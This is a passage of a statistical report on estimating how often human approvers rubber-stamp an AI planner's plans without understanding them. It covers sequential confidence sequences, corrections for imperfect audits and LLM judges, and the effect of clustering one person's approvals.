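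Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the organisation recalculates its 95% bound after every audit, intending to stop as soon as the bound is below 5%. It can stop at the 59th audit if there have been no failures, at the 93rd if there has been one, and so on. The chance of stopping at each of these points is small, but each additional one makes it more likely that the organisation will wrongly conclude that the rate is below 5%.

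| Audits the organisation is willing to do | Chance of wrongly "showing" a rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 11.7% |

With no limit on the number of audits, the bound would eventually fall below 5% by chance alone. The organisation may not notice its mistake, because each bound would have been correct if the organisation had planned that sample size.

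One fix is to divide the 5% risk among a fixed number of looks at the data, which is called the Bonferroni correction. If the organisation plans five looks, it can allow each a risk of 1%, but it then needs 90 clean audits to get its bound below 5%, instead of the 59 it would need with a single look. *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on online experiments, notes that the correction becomes more conservative as the number of looks grows.

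### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a bound after each observation, and with at least 95% probability all of the bounds are correct. The organisation can therefore check them as often as it likes and stop for any reason. The mathematics goes back to a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville, and *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) credits Herbert Robbins with pioneering work on sequential intervals around 1970.

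The method can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler who thinks the rubber-stamping rate is below 5% starts with £1 and bets most of the money on each audit being clean, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%. A clean audit multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, a gain of about 4.2%, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, which leaves a fifth. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most one in twenty, however many audits are done. If it does reach £20, the organisation can reject a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

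| Failures | Audits needed with a fixed sample | Audits needed with this bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

The columns differ because being able to check the result after every audit requires extra audits. The gambler could avoid these by staking everything each time. Each clean audit would then multiply the money by 1/0.95, and it would reach £20 after exactly 59 clean audits, as in the zero-failure formula. But a single failure would leave the gambler with nothing to stake on later audits. With smaller stakes, the money grows more slowly, but a failure doesn't wipe it out.

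To turn the bet into an upper bound, the organisation keeps a separate account for every possible rate. The bound at any moment is the highest rate whose account has not yet reached £20. With a similar bet against a rate of 10%, the account reaches £20 after 36 clean audits, whereas a fixed sample needs 29. The organisation in the example could do the seven extra audits.

If the number of audits has a known limit, the bounds can be narrower. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) develops bounds of this kind, which are valid only up to a maximum sample size. However, they rely on large-sample approximations, which are doubtful when the auditors have seen only one or two failures.

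### From election audits to financial audits

Election officials use sequential methods to check results against paper ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and count them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the maximum probability that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

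Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, based such audits on confidence sequences. Officials track a lower bound on the winner's share against each rival, and can stop when every bound exceeds one half. The paper demonstrated this with results from the 2019 Canadian election in Waterloo, Ontario, where the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. A simulated audit confirmed the win after roughly 160 ballots. Officials could also have kept counting for extra assurance without raising the risk.

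An organisation that audits approvals can borrow the stopping rule but not the full hand count. If its money runs out before the bound falls below 5%, it cannot examine the other 900 or more approvals, so it needs a rule for undecided cases. Treating them as failures keeps the risk of trusting a bad group at 5%, but many good groups will fail only because the budget was small.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to company accounts. The auditor estimates the share of the recorded money that is misstated, and stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Large transactions count for more than small ones, and the method can use an AI system's predictions to choose which to examine. If all items have equal weight, it reduces to the earlier methods used for elections. Plan approvals fit this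 simpler case as long as every rubber stamp counts the same. An organisation that cares more about high-stakes plans could give them more weight, but it would then be estimating something other than the rubber-stamping rate.

Setting separate bounds for several teams also takes many more audits with confidence sequences. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one bound for a whole population with a set of bounds that must all hold for its parts. In a simplified case with four equal groups, combining separate bounds makes the overall bound at least twice as wide, so reaching a decision takes roughly four times as many observations. If management needs only one decision about all 20 approvers, it should pool their audits.

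### When the programme runs for years

Unlike the ballots in an election count, a rubber-stamping rate can change between audits, as approvers leave, workloads grow or a new planner writes longer plans. Pooling audits from several quarters gives a bound on the average rate, which may be a poor guide to the current one. Suppose the organisation does 15 audits a quarter and all 60 in a year are clean. It can report with 95% confidence that the average rate for the year was below 5%. But the 15 audits from the latest quarter, taken alone, are compatible with a rate of up to 18%.

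Deciding separately each quarter avoids that problem but gives a group repeated chances to pass. A group with a constant rate of 5% has only a 5% chance of passing in a given quarter, but about a 64% chance of passing at least once in five years. A single pass therefore doesn't prove that a group with a long record of failures has improved. Under the 59-audit rule, a group with a constant rate of 1% would fail in almost half of all quarters, so a single failure is also weak evidence of change.

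Manufacturers deal with this by linking the decisions. NIST quotes the statistician Edward Schilling, who compared a single sampling plan to "a lone sniper" and a scheme of linked plans to "a fusillade". ISO describes schemes for a continuing series of batches in which poor results lead to stricter criteria or a halt in sampling inspection. These switching rules provide much of the customer's protection, but they need a long series of batches to work, and one batch per quarter gives only four a year.

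A cumulative sum chart detects a gradual or sudden rise in the rate more quickly. It uses the scores from Wald's test of 2% against 10%. Each failed audit adds 1.61 to the total and each pass subtracts 0.085, but the total never falls below zero. The chart signals an alarm when the total reaches 2.94. Two failures with no more than three passes between them will trigger it, as will three failures with no more than 22 passes among them. Because the total cannot go below zero, years of good results cannot hide a recent decline.

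With 40 random audits a quarter and a steady rate of 2%, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 500 audits, or roughly every three years. If the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm comes after about 30 audits on average, less than a quarter's work. A rise to 5% takes nearly 90 audits to detect, or more than two quarters. An organisation that wants faster warnings can lower the alarm level and accept more false alarms. An alarm gives a reason to investigate but no estimate of the new rate.

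Only randomly chosen audits should go into the chart. Auditors who look for problems will find more of them in years when they search harder, so Bodkin and colleagues also want some audits chosen at random to make trends meaningful.

An organisation needs new evidence after a known change, even if no alarm has sounded. Financial auditors often test a control partway through the year and then have to determine whether it still worked at the end. GAO bases the amount of further testing on the earlier results, the length of the remaining period and whether the control has changed significantly. It also requires auditors to do more than ask the managers. If the organisation replaces its AI planner mid-quarter, it should treat the approvals before and after as separate populations until it has audited enough of the new ones.

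## Correcting for audits that give the wrong verdict

The sample sizes and decision rules so far assume that every verdict is correct. But auditors will pass some people who didn't understand the plan when they approved it but crammed for the meeting, and fail some who understood it but have since forgotten it. We can describe these errors with two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the probability that an audit fails someone who approved a plan without understanding it, and specificity is the probability that it passes someone who understood it. Nobody has published either figure for deep audits, so the values below are assumptions.

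### Rubber stamps that pass the audit

Suppose auditors never fail an understood approval but catch only 70% of rubber stamps. An audit then fails with probability Se × p, where Se is the sensitivity and p the true rate, and the zero-failure formula becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − Se × p).

For a rate of 5%, Se × p is 3.5%, and the 59 clean audits become 85.

| Sensitivity | Clean audits needed to rule out a 5% rate | Hours, at 20 per audit |
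|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 1,320 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 1,480 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 2,380 |

Vets use the same calculation to show that a region is free of a disease, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Ausvet's *Important formulae for surveillance* rearranges it to give an upper bound on the rate after a clean sample, which is the ordinary bound divided by the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.7, 40 clean audits give an upper bound of 10.3% instead of 7.2%.

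The sensitivity is an average over different kinds of rubber stamp, so it can change. If approvers learn to cram for audits and the sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a constant rubber-stamping rate of 10% will produce failures in 5% of audits instead of 8%, which would look like an improvement to management.

### Understood approvals that fail the audit

When the true rate is low, false failures distort the estimate more than missed cases do, because nearly every audit is of someone who understood the plan. At a rate of 5%, an average of 95 audits in 100 could produce a false failure, while only five could miss someone who approved a plan without understanding it.

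A target set by Bodkin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the problem might be. In their proposed pilot, auditors grade each audit separately before discussing it, and should agree at least 90% of the time. The target covers the grades for individual topics and the presence of minor gaps, and is meant to test whether the grading rules are clear. Suppose that two auditors also agreed 90% of the time on the final yes-or-no verdict, that they made their mistakes independently, and that they were equally likely to err in either direction. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

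a² + (1 − a)² = 0.9,

which gives an accuracy of about 94.7% each.

At a true rate of 5%, roughly half of failed audits are false failures. Correct failures make up 4.74% of all audits (0.947 × 5%) and false failures 5.01% (0.053 × 95%), so about 9.8% of audits fail. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are genuine. The table applies it to this example.

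| True rate | Audits that fail | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 33% |
| 25% | 27.6% | 14% |

An organisation with no uncomprehended approvals at all would get through 59 audits without a failure only about 4% of the time.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than this example suggests. Two auditors who ignored the answers and each failed a random 5% of approvals would agree 90.5% of the time, and two who passed every approval would always agree. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would also not measure agreement precisely. If the auditors agreed on 20 of 22 verdicts, the 95% interval for their agreement would run from 71% to 99%. Under the same assumptions, their accuracy could be from 82% to 99%.

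### Allowing for some false failures

An organisation that expects some audits to fail people wrongly can raise the acceptance number, which is the most failures it will tolerate in the sample. Stevenson describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that does this for imperfect tests on animals. Ausvet's online calculator, *FreeCalc*, finds the sample size and acceptance number together.

For deep audits, the resulting samples are very large. If audits correctly classify 94.7% of rubber stamps and 94.7% of other approvals, a group with no rubber stamps fails 5.3% of its audits, and a group with 5% rubber stamps fails 9.8%. Telling the two groups apart with a 5% risk of each type of error takes about 370 audits, or 7,400 hours of work, with roughly 26 failures allowed.

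The cut-off also depends on knowing the specificity. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which sets cut-offs for tapeworm surveys, warns that officials who assume too low a specificity dismiss real infections as false positives and may wrongly declare a region free of disease. It also warns that if they assume too high a specificity, they may wrongly decide that the disease is still there. The 370-audit rule is just as sensitive to these errors. If the specificity were really 97%, a group with a 5% rate would pass nearly 40% of the time instead of 5%. If it were 92%, a group with no rubber stamps would pass only about 28% of the time.

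An organisation that only needs a safe upper bound can count every failure as genuine and divide the ordinary bound by the sensitivity. With one failure in 40 audits and a sensitivity of 0.8, the bound is 11.3% / 0.8, or about 14%. False failures can only make this bound higher than necessary.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

To estimate the rate itself, the organisation can work backwards from the share of audits that fail. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* from the two ways in which a test can come out positive. For audits, the failure rate f is made up of rubber stamps that the auditors catch and understood approvals that they wrongly fail:

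f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p),

where Sp is the specificity. Collecting the terms in p gives

f = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp),

and solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose that 12 of 100 audits fail, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the specificity is 0.95. The estimated share of rubber stamps is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.75, which is about 9.3%. If 9.3 of the 100 approvals were rubber stamps, the auditors would catch about 7.5 of them and wrongly fail about 4.5 of the other 90.7, which adds up to the 12 failed audits.

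The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, measures how well the audits distinguish people who understood the plan they approved from people who did not. It is 1 if the audits are perfect and 0 if auditors fail both groups equally often. At 0, no correction is possible because the verdicts contain no information about the rate.

The formula can also give impossible answers. With three failures in 100 and the same error rates, the estimate is −2.7%. Edwards and colleagues treat a negative estimate as a sign that the assumed error rates may not fit the data, but it can also occur by chance in a small sample. At a specificity of 0.95, a group with no rubber stamps would have three or fewer failures in 100 audits about a quarter of the time. It would have no failures less than 1% of the time, so that result would suggest that the specificity is above 0.95.

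### How the uncertainty grows

Correcting the estimate makes it less precise. The standard error of the uncorrected 12% is 3.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 raises it to 4.3 points, even if the organisation knows the two error rates exactly. It will usually have to estimate them from calibration cases (approvals whose true status it knows), which adds uncertainty.

Researchers who use a language model to grade other models' answers have the same difficulty, because the AI judge makes mistakes and people can check only some of its verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this approximation for the variance of the corrected estimate:

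[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of ordinary audits, m₀ the number of calibration cases that were truly understood, and m₁ the number that were truly rubber stamps. Their confidence interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count. This makes the interval more reliable in small samples but moves it off centre. The table applies their method to 12 failures in 100 audits.

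| What the organisation knows about its audits | Estimated rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes they are perfect | 12% | 3.2 points | 7% to 20% |
| Knows that Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.95 | 9.3% | 4.3 points | 2% to 20% |
| Estimated both from 100 cases of each kind | 9.3% | 5.1 points | 0% to 21% |
| Estimated both from 20 cases of each kind | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 0% to 23% |

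In the last two rows, the organisation can no longer exclude the possibility that all 12 failures were false.

Edwards and colleagues' example has the same problem. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which the validation study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

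The choice of interval also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly, and that several common alternatives treat the error rates as known. Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true value close to the stated 95% of the time in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration cases, but that result is a weaker guide for an organisation with a few dozen audits.

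### Dividing the work between calibration and measurement

With 20 calibration cases of each kind, nearly all the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, so an equal split is wasteful. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of perhaps ten cases of each kind and then using the results to divide the rest. When error rates are low, the best ratio of understood cases to rubber stamps is approximately

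(1/f − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)].

In the example, this is 7.33 × 0.5, or about 3.7. Out of 40 calibration cases, about 31 should be understood approvals and nine rubber stamps. This split reduces the standard error from 7.4 to 6.6 points.

The same variance formula gives the best split between measurement and calibration audits. With 140 audits, the best split is about 80 for measurement and 60 for calibration. This gives a standard error of 6.3 points, only slightly lower than with 100 and 40. An organisation that plans to reuse its calibration in later quarters can justify doing more calibration audits at the start.

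If the organisation can establish the truth about a sample of real approvals, it may do better to estimate the rate directly from that sample. Lee and colleagues compare two uses of a fixed number of true assessments: calibrating a fallible judge, or assessing a random sample. They assume that the judge, once calibrated, can grade unlimited cases for free. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibration gives the more precise estimate of a 5% rate only when both are above about 96%. The auditors in the agreement example would fall short of this, and their audits are costly. Lee and colleagues also measured seven AI judges against people's choices between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough.

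A compromise is to determine the correct verdict for a random subset of the audited approvals and correct the overall failure rate by the average error found there. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. For example, a more thorough panel might re-examine 25 of the 100 audited approvals and find that the audits wrongly failed two and wrongly passed one. The audits then overstated the failure rate by a net one case in 25, or four percentage points, so the estimate falls from 12% to 8%.

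Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that refined versions of this method were much more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judges were poor. In their tests on real chatbot comparisons, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave nearly useless 90% intervals, 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the refined methods gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

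These methods require the calibration cases to be a random sample of the population. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the effect of breaking this requirement by changing the share of good answers in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%. Its own method, which also uses a calibration set to learn what the judge's scores mean, was then wrong by 14 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about one point of the truth on average, but its intervals were roughly nine times as wide. An organisation that calibrates on specially arranged cases, where half may be rubber stamps, therefore needs Rogan–Gladen despite the wider intervals.

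### Borrowed error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the mix of cases differs between the calibration set and the real audits, but it requires auditors to make mistakes at the same rate in both. Measuring the error rates once and applying them to every team can therefore produce badly wrong estimates, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

In one of his tests, an AI judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers, and the correction magnified this mismatch because it divides by Se + Sp − 1.

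The same could happen between two teams of approvers. Suppose both have a true rate of 5%, and the auditors' sensitivity is 0.8 for both. Their specificity is 0.95 for the first team but 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second team's plans are longer and people forget more of them. The first team will fail 8.75% of its audits and the second 13.5%. If the organisation corrects both figures using a specificity of 0.95, it will get 5% for the first team and 11.3% for the second, and may conclude that the second team is more than twice as careless.

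Fiedler advises estimating the error rates separately for each group, publishing them with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim if they seem to differ. However, using the same correction for both groups can mislead even when their error rates seem similar. In his mathematics test, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates for them were not clearly different, but the first model still came out significantly behind after the shared correction.

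### Where a true standard could come from

An organisation cannot check its audits against a better test, as it could with a blood test, because there is no better test of what someone understood last month. It has to find a substitute, and each substitute rests on assumptions.

One option is to create approvals where it is already known whether the approver understood the plan. Some volunteers go through a realistic plan with its author until they meet the written standard, while others see only a title and a two-line summary. All of them then approve the plan. After the usual delay and notice, auditors audit every volunteer without knowing which briefing each one received. This method assumes that the briefing determines who understood the plan, and that auditors are as accurate with volunteers as with real approvers.

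The second assumption is doubtful. A real rubber-stamper has often read part of the plan, knows the system and may have watched the plan run. That person is probably harder to catch than someone who saw two lines. Disease testing in cattle has shown a similar gap. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for the disease had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%. Ruling out a 5% rate would take 71 clean audits if their sensitivity were 83%, and 101 if it were 59%.

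Staged approvals also take a lot of work, because each needs a full audit. Even if the auditors failed all 20 volunteers who had seen only the summary, the sensitivity could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the specificity is above 95% would require 59 well-briefed volunteers, all of whom would have to pass.

Another option is to have two auditors judge the same real approvals and infer their accuracy from how often they agree. Bodkin and colleagues already plan to use two auditors in their pilot, so having each give a separate verdict would add little work. But agreement alone cannot determine the rubber-stamping rate. Suppose that in 100 audits, both auditors fail five approvals, both pass 85 and they disagree about ten. If the auditors never fail an understood approval, these results fit a rate of 20%, with each auditor missing half of the rubber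 stamps. If the auditors never miss a rubber stamp, the same results fit a rate of 4.7%, with each auditor wrongly failing about 6% of the understood approvals. The first rate is four times the tolerable rate, and the second is just below it.

To choose between them, the organisation has to make an assumption about the errors, such as that they are equally common in both directions. It also has to assume that the auditors err independently. That is unlikely if both attend the same meeting, because an approver who has forgotten the plan will mislead them both. Comparing two groups with different rubber-stamping rates gives enough equations to solve for every unknown, but only if the auditors' error rates are the same in both groups. That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test.

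A latent class model extends this approach to several imperfect measures, such as two auditors' verdicts, a quiz and the approval records. It treats understanding as a hidden yes-or-no property and finds the rate of understanding and the measures' error rates that best explain the pattern of results, often using prior beliefs about the errors. Meletis and colleagues warn that the hidden property may not be the one the researchers intended. If articulate people do better on every measure whether or not they understood the plan, the model may estimate the share of approvers who are inarticulate instead of the share who did not understand.

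Staged approvals seem the best of these options, because they test the auditors against something other than auditors' opinions. This method probably overestimates sensitivity, so the organisation should also calculate its bound with a lower value.

### A second audit of every failure

Surveys for rare diseases usually assume perfect specificity. Meletis and colleagues explain that this assumption is reasonable when officials follow up every positive result until they confirm or refute it, but may not be when they run no confirmatory tests or the disease is common.

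An organisation can do the same by counting an approval as a rubber stamp only if it also fails a second audit. If auditors are 94.7% accurate and err independently, an approval of a plan the person understood fails both audits only 0.28% of the time. Sensitivity falls from 94.7% to 89.7%, because some rubber stamps that fail the first audit pass the second, so ruling out a 5% rate of rubber stamps takes 66 first audits without a confirmed failure. A group with no rubber stamps would pass this rule 83% of the time, compared with 4% for the 59-audit rule without confirmation.

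Second audits add little work when failures are rare. A group with no rubber stamps would need three or four on average, and one with 5% rubber stamps would need six or seven. At 20 hours each, they would add roughly 70 to 130 hours to the 1,320 for the first audits. Using a larger sample to allow for false failures would instead take 7,400 hours.

When audits are less sensitive, requiring a second audit to confirm the first misses a larger share of the rubber stamps the first one caught. If each audit catches 80% of rubber stamps, two in a row catch only 64%, and the number of first audits needed rises from 74 to 93. The organisation has to use the 64% figure in its calculations.

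Here too, the second audit may not be independent of the first, since an approver may pass the second meeting with what they learned in the first. For the same reason, Bodkin and colleagues want appeals to rely mainly on the original meeting, even though their review board can order a new audit by a different team. A second auditor could instead work from the recording and the approval records. This is cheaper and gives the approver no chance to cram further, but it cannot correct a failure caused by forgetting, because the approver's answers are the same. If second audits overturned only half of the false failures, a group with no rubber stamps would pass the 66-audit rule about 17% of the time.

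A second auditor who receives only failures knows what the first auditor decided. Mixing in some randomly chosen passes would hide the first verdict and could help the organisation find approvals given without understanding that the first auditor missed.

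## Why several approvals by one person count for less

Rubber-stamping is partly a habit. Someone who approved Monday's plan without reading it probably did the same on Tuesday, so after examining Monday's approval, auditors learn less from Tuesday's than from someone else's. The sample sizes given so far do not account for this. Bodkin and colleagues state that they assumed independent failures in their table of audit numbers.

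The assumption can matter a lot. Suppose that in a large laboratory a quarter of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If auditors examine 17 randomly chosen teams once each, all 17 audits will pass less than 1% of the time. If they divide the 17 audits among four randomly chosen teams, all will pass about 32% of the time.

A simple random sample of the approval log is enough if the organisation only wants the rate in that log. The earlier figure of 57 clean audits for 1,000 approvals holds whether one person gave all 50 rubber stamps or 20 people gave two or three each. How the rubber stamps are spread across people matters when auditors save preparation by picking a few people and examining several approvals by each. It also matters when management wants to apply the result to people outside the log, such as next year's recruits.

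### How alike one person's approvals are

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. Here, a cluster is all the approvals given by one person. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the verdicts on two approvals from the same cluster:

ρ = (P₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the overall failure rate and P₂ is the probability that two approvals by the same randomly chosen person both fail. If people have no habits, P₂ is p² and ρ is 0. If everyone either rubber-stamps every plan or none, P₂ equals p and ρ is 1. The same rate of 5% can go with very different correlations.

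| How 5% of approvals come to be rubber stamps | P₂ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 approvers rubber-stamp 5% of their plans | 0.25% | 0 |
| Two approvers rubber-stamp half of theirs, the rest none | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| One approver rubber-stamps everything, the rest nothing | 5% | 1 |

The examples below use a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation and a 5% failure rate, someone who has failed one audit has about a one in three chance of failing another.

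Nobody has measured the correlation between one person's plan approvals, and figures from medicine vary widely. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) reanalysed 31 studies and found a median of 0.01 across 1,039 variables, with a maximum of 0.84. The correlation for rubber-stamping is probably towards the higher end, because one person gives every approval in a cluster, whereas patients who share a doctor still differ in most ways. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Intraclass Correlation*, substantial correlation can be expected when the outcome measures compliance. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates of 0.28 for how well nurses communicate and 0.2 for the quality of care in health facilities.

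If the organisation estimates ρ from quiz scores, it should first convert them to passes and failures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the correlation between these verdicts can be higher or lower than the correlation between scores. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, and the most extreme 5% count as failures, the correlation between verdicts is only about 0.27. In a set of reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph, the scores were almost uncorrelated, but there was a correlation of 0.06 in whether they exceeded a high cut-off.

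### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering raises the number of audits needed. If auditors examine m approvals by each person, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent audits that would be equally informative. Suppose the organisation does 60 audits, six on each of ten approvers. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5, so the 60 audits are as informative as 24 independent ones. If none fail, the upper bound is about 11.7% instead of 4.9%.

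The next table gives the bound after 60 clean audits in an organisation with hundreds of approvers.

| Correlation | 30 approvers, 2 audits each | 10 approvers, 6 each | 5 approvers, 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 11.7% | 19.3% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 25.9% | 45.1% |

Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial of medical advice with four doctors and 32 patients each. The correlation between patients of the same doctor was only 0.017, but the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent patients, and the trial's power fell from 80% to 61%. Restoring the power would have taken almost 320 patients with four doctors, but 160 would have been enough with 16 doctors.

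Audits lose more information when they are spread unevenly across people. Suppose auditors examine 24 approvals by one person and four by each of nine others. The average is still six per person, but most pairs of approvals by the same person come from the one with 24. Noonan uses the classical correction, which replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of items. Here that gives 720/60, or 12, so the 60 audits provide only as much information as 14 independent ones.

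However many approvals auditors examine from the same k people, the estimated rate can be no more precise than one from k/ρ independent audits, where ρ is the correlation between approvals by the same person. For ten people and a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 33 independent audits.

### When no audit fails

The 11.7% bound is approximate. The design effect describes how much an estimated rate varies from sample to sample. The bound after a clean sample depends instead on the probability of seeing no failures, which ρ alone does not determine. Clean audits can't be used to estimate ρ either, because every verdict is the same.

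When a survey records no events, the effective sample size is undefined under the US standards in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017). Analysts then use the actual sample size, and a reviewer decides whether to publish the result. For the 60 audits, this would bring the bound back to 4.9% by treating each person's approvals as independent of each other, so assuming a correlation is more cautious.

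The beta-binomial model gives a fuller treatment. It assumes that each approver has a personal rubber-stamping rate drawn from a beta distribution, the same family that served as priors earlier. The distribution's parameters are pθ and (1 − p)θ, where θ = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The probability that m audits of one person all pass is then

(1 − p) × (1 − pθ/(θ + 1)) × … × (1 − pθ/(θ + m − 1)).

Each audit a person passes makes it more likely that they read the plans, which raises their chance of passing the next one. Suppose people approve 5% of plans without understanding them, and the correlation between audits of the same person is 0.3. A person then has a 95% chance of passing the first audit. If they pass the first five, they have a 98.4% chance of passing the sixth.

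Raising the product to the tenth power gives the probability that all 60 audits of ten people pass. At a rate of 5%, that probability is 18%, compared with 4.6% for independent audits. A rule that allows no failures would therefore pass a bad group about four times as often as intended. The upper bound is 8.7%, which is lower than the design effect would give but still well above the tolerable rate.

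The bound depends on the assumption of a beta distribution. With the same correlation, the bound would be 10.3% if some approvers rubber-stamped about 37% of their plans and the others none. It would be 6.5% if about 2% of approvers rubber-stamped every plan and the rest rubber-stamped plans occasionally. An organisation that reports a single figure should say which pattern it assumed.

Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues used the beta-binomial model to plan checks on community health workers in Rwanda. Each worker kept records on 40 to 60 households, and a supervisor's area had about 1,000 households, almost the same structure as the running example. The plan had to separate areas with 5% faulty records from areas with 25%, with at most a 10% risk of either error. Without clustering, a sample of 20 households would be enough. With a correlation of 0.2 among the same worker's records, 20 households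 are still enough if each comes from a different worker, but the total rises to 60 if the sample covers only five workers and to 160 if it covers only four.

The model also assumes an unlimited number of approvers, so it overstates the risk when there are few. Suppose that each of 20 approvers rubber-stamps either everything or nothing, and that auditors check ten of them at random and find no failures. The table above gives a bound of 25.9%. But if four of the 20 rubber-stamped everything, a random sample of ten would miss all four only 4.3% of the time. The organisation can therefore rule out four such people but not three, so the bound is three in 20, or 15%.

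Estimating the correlation from earlier audits is risky. In one simulation, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues sampled five records from each of four workers, with an error rate of 5% and a true correlation of 0.2. The average estimate was 0.1, and nearly half of the samples produced no estimate. The researchers recommend assuming a cautiously high correlation when planning.

### Two approvers who rubber-stamp everything

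Suppose that two of the organisation's 20 approvers rubber-stamp every plan and the other 18 understand all of theirs. The rubber-stamping rate is 10%. If auditors choose five approvers at random, the probability that they miss both is

(15 × 14) / (20 × 19),

or about 55%. The number of approvals they examine makes no difference. They could audit all 250 approvals by those five people, which would take 5,000 hours, and would still find nothing more than half the time.

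Twenty audits can do much better.

| How the organisation uses 20 audits | Chance of missing both people |
|---|---|
| 5 random approvers, 4 audits each | 55% |
| 10 random approvers, 2 audits each | 24% |
| 20 approvals drawn at random from the log | 12% |
| 1 audit of each of the 20 approvers | 0% |

The last row assumes perfect audits. If each audit has only an 80% chance of catching a rubber stamp, auditing each approver once misses both people 4% of the time and finds only one of them 32% of the time.

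Clustering helps when the audits are spread across people. If everyone is consistent, auditing one approval shows how a person treats all 50. If people are less consistent, the overall rate could still be fairly high after 20 clean audits, since everyone could be rubber-stamping about 14% of their plans.

The organisation can rule out a rate of 5% for the quarter, without assuming any correlation, if it audits three approvals from each approver and all 60 audits pass. If 50 of the 1,000 approvals were rubber stamps, the chance of all 60 audits passing would be at most 4.3%. The chance is highest when the rubber stamps are spread as evenly as possible across approvers, and it falls if they are concentrated in particular people. Auditing a fixed number of approvals from each person is a simple form of stratified selection.

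### When auditing one person several times is worthwhile

Auditing several approvals by the same person can still make sense if most of the cost lies in starting with someone new. An auditor may have to learn about the systems that the person works on before asking about any particular plan. If this takes F hours per person, and each approval takes another V hours, the most efficient number of audits per person is about

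√[(F / V) × (1 − ρ) / ρ].

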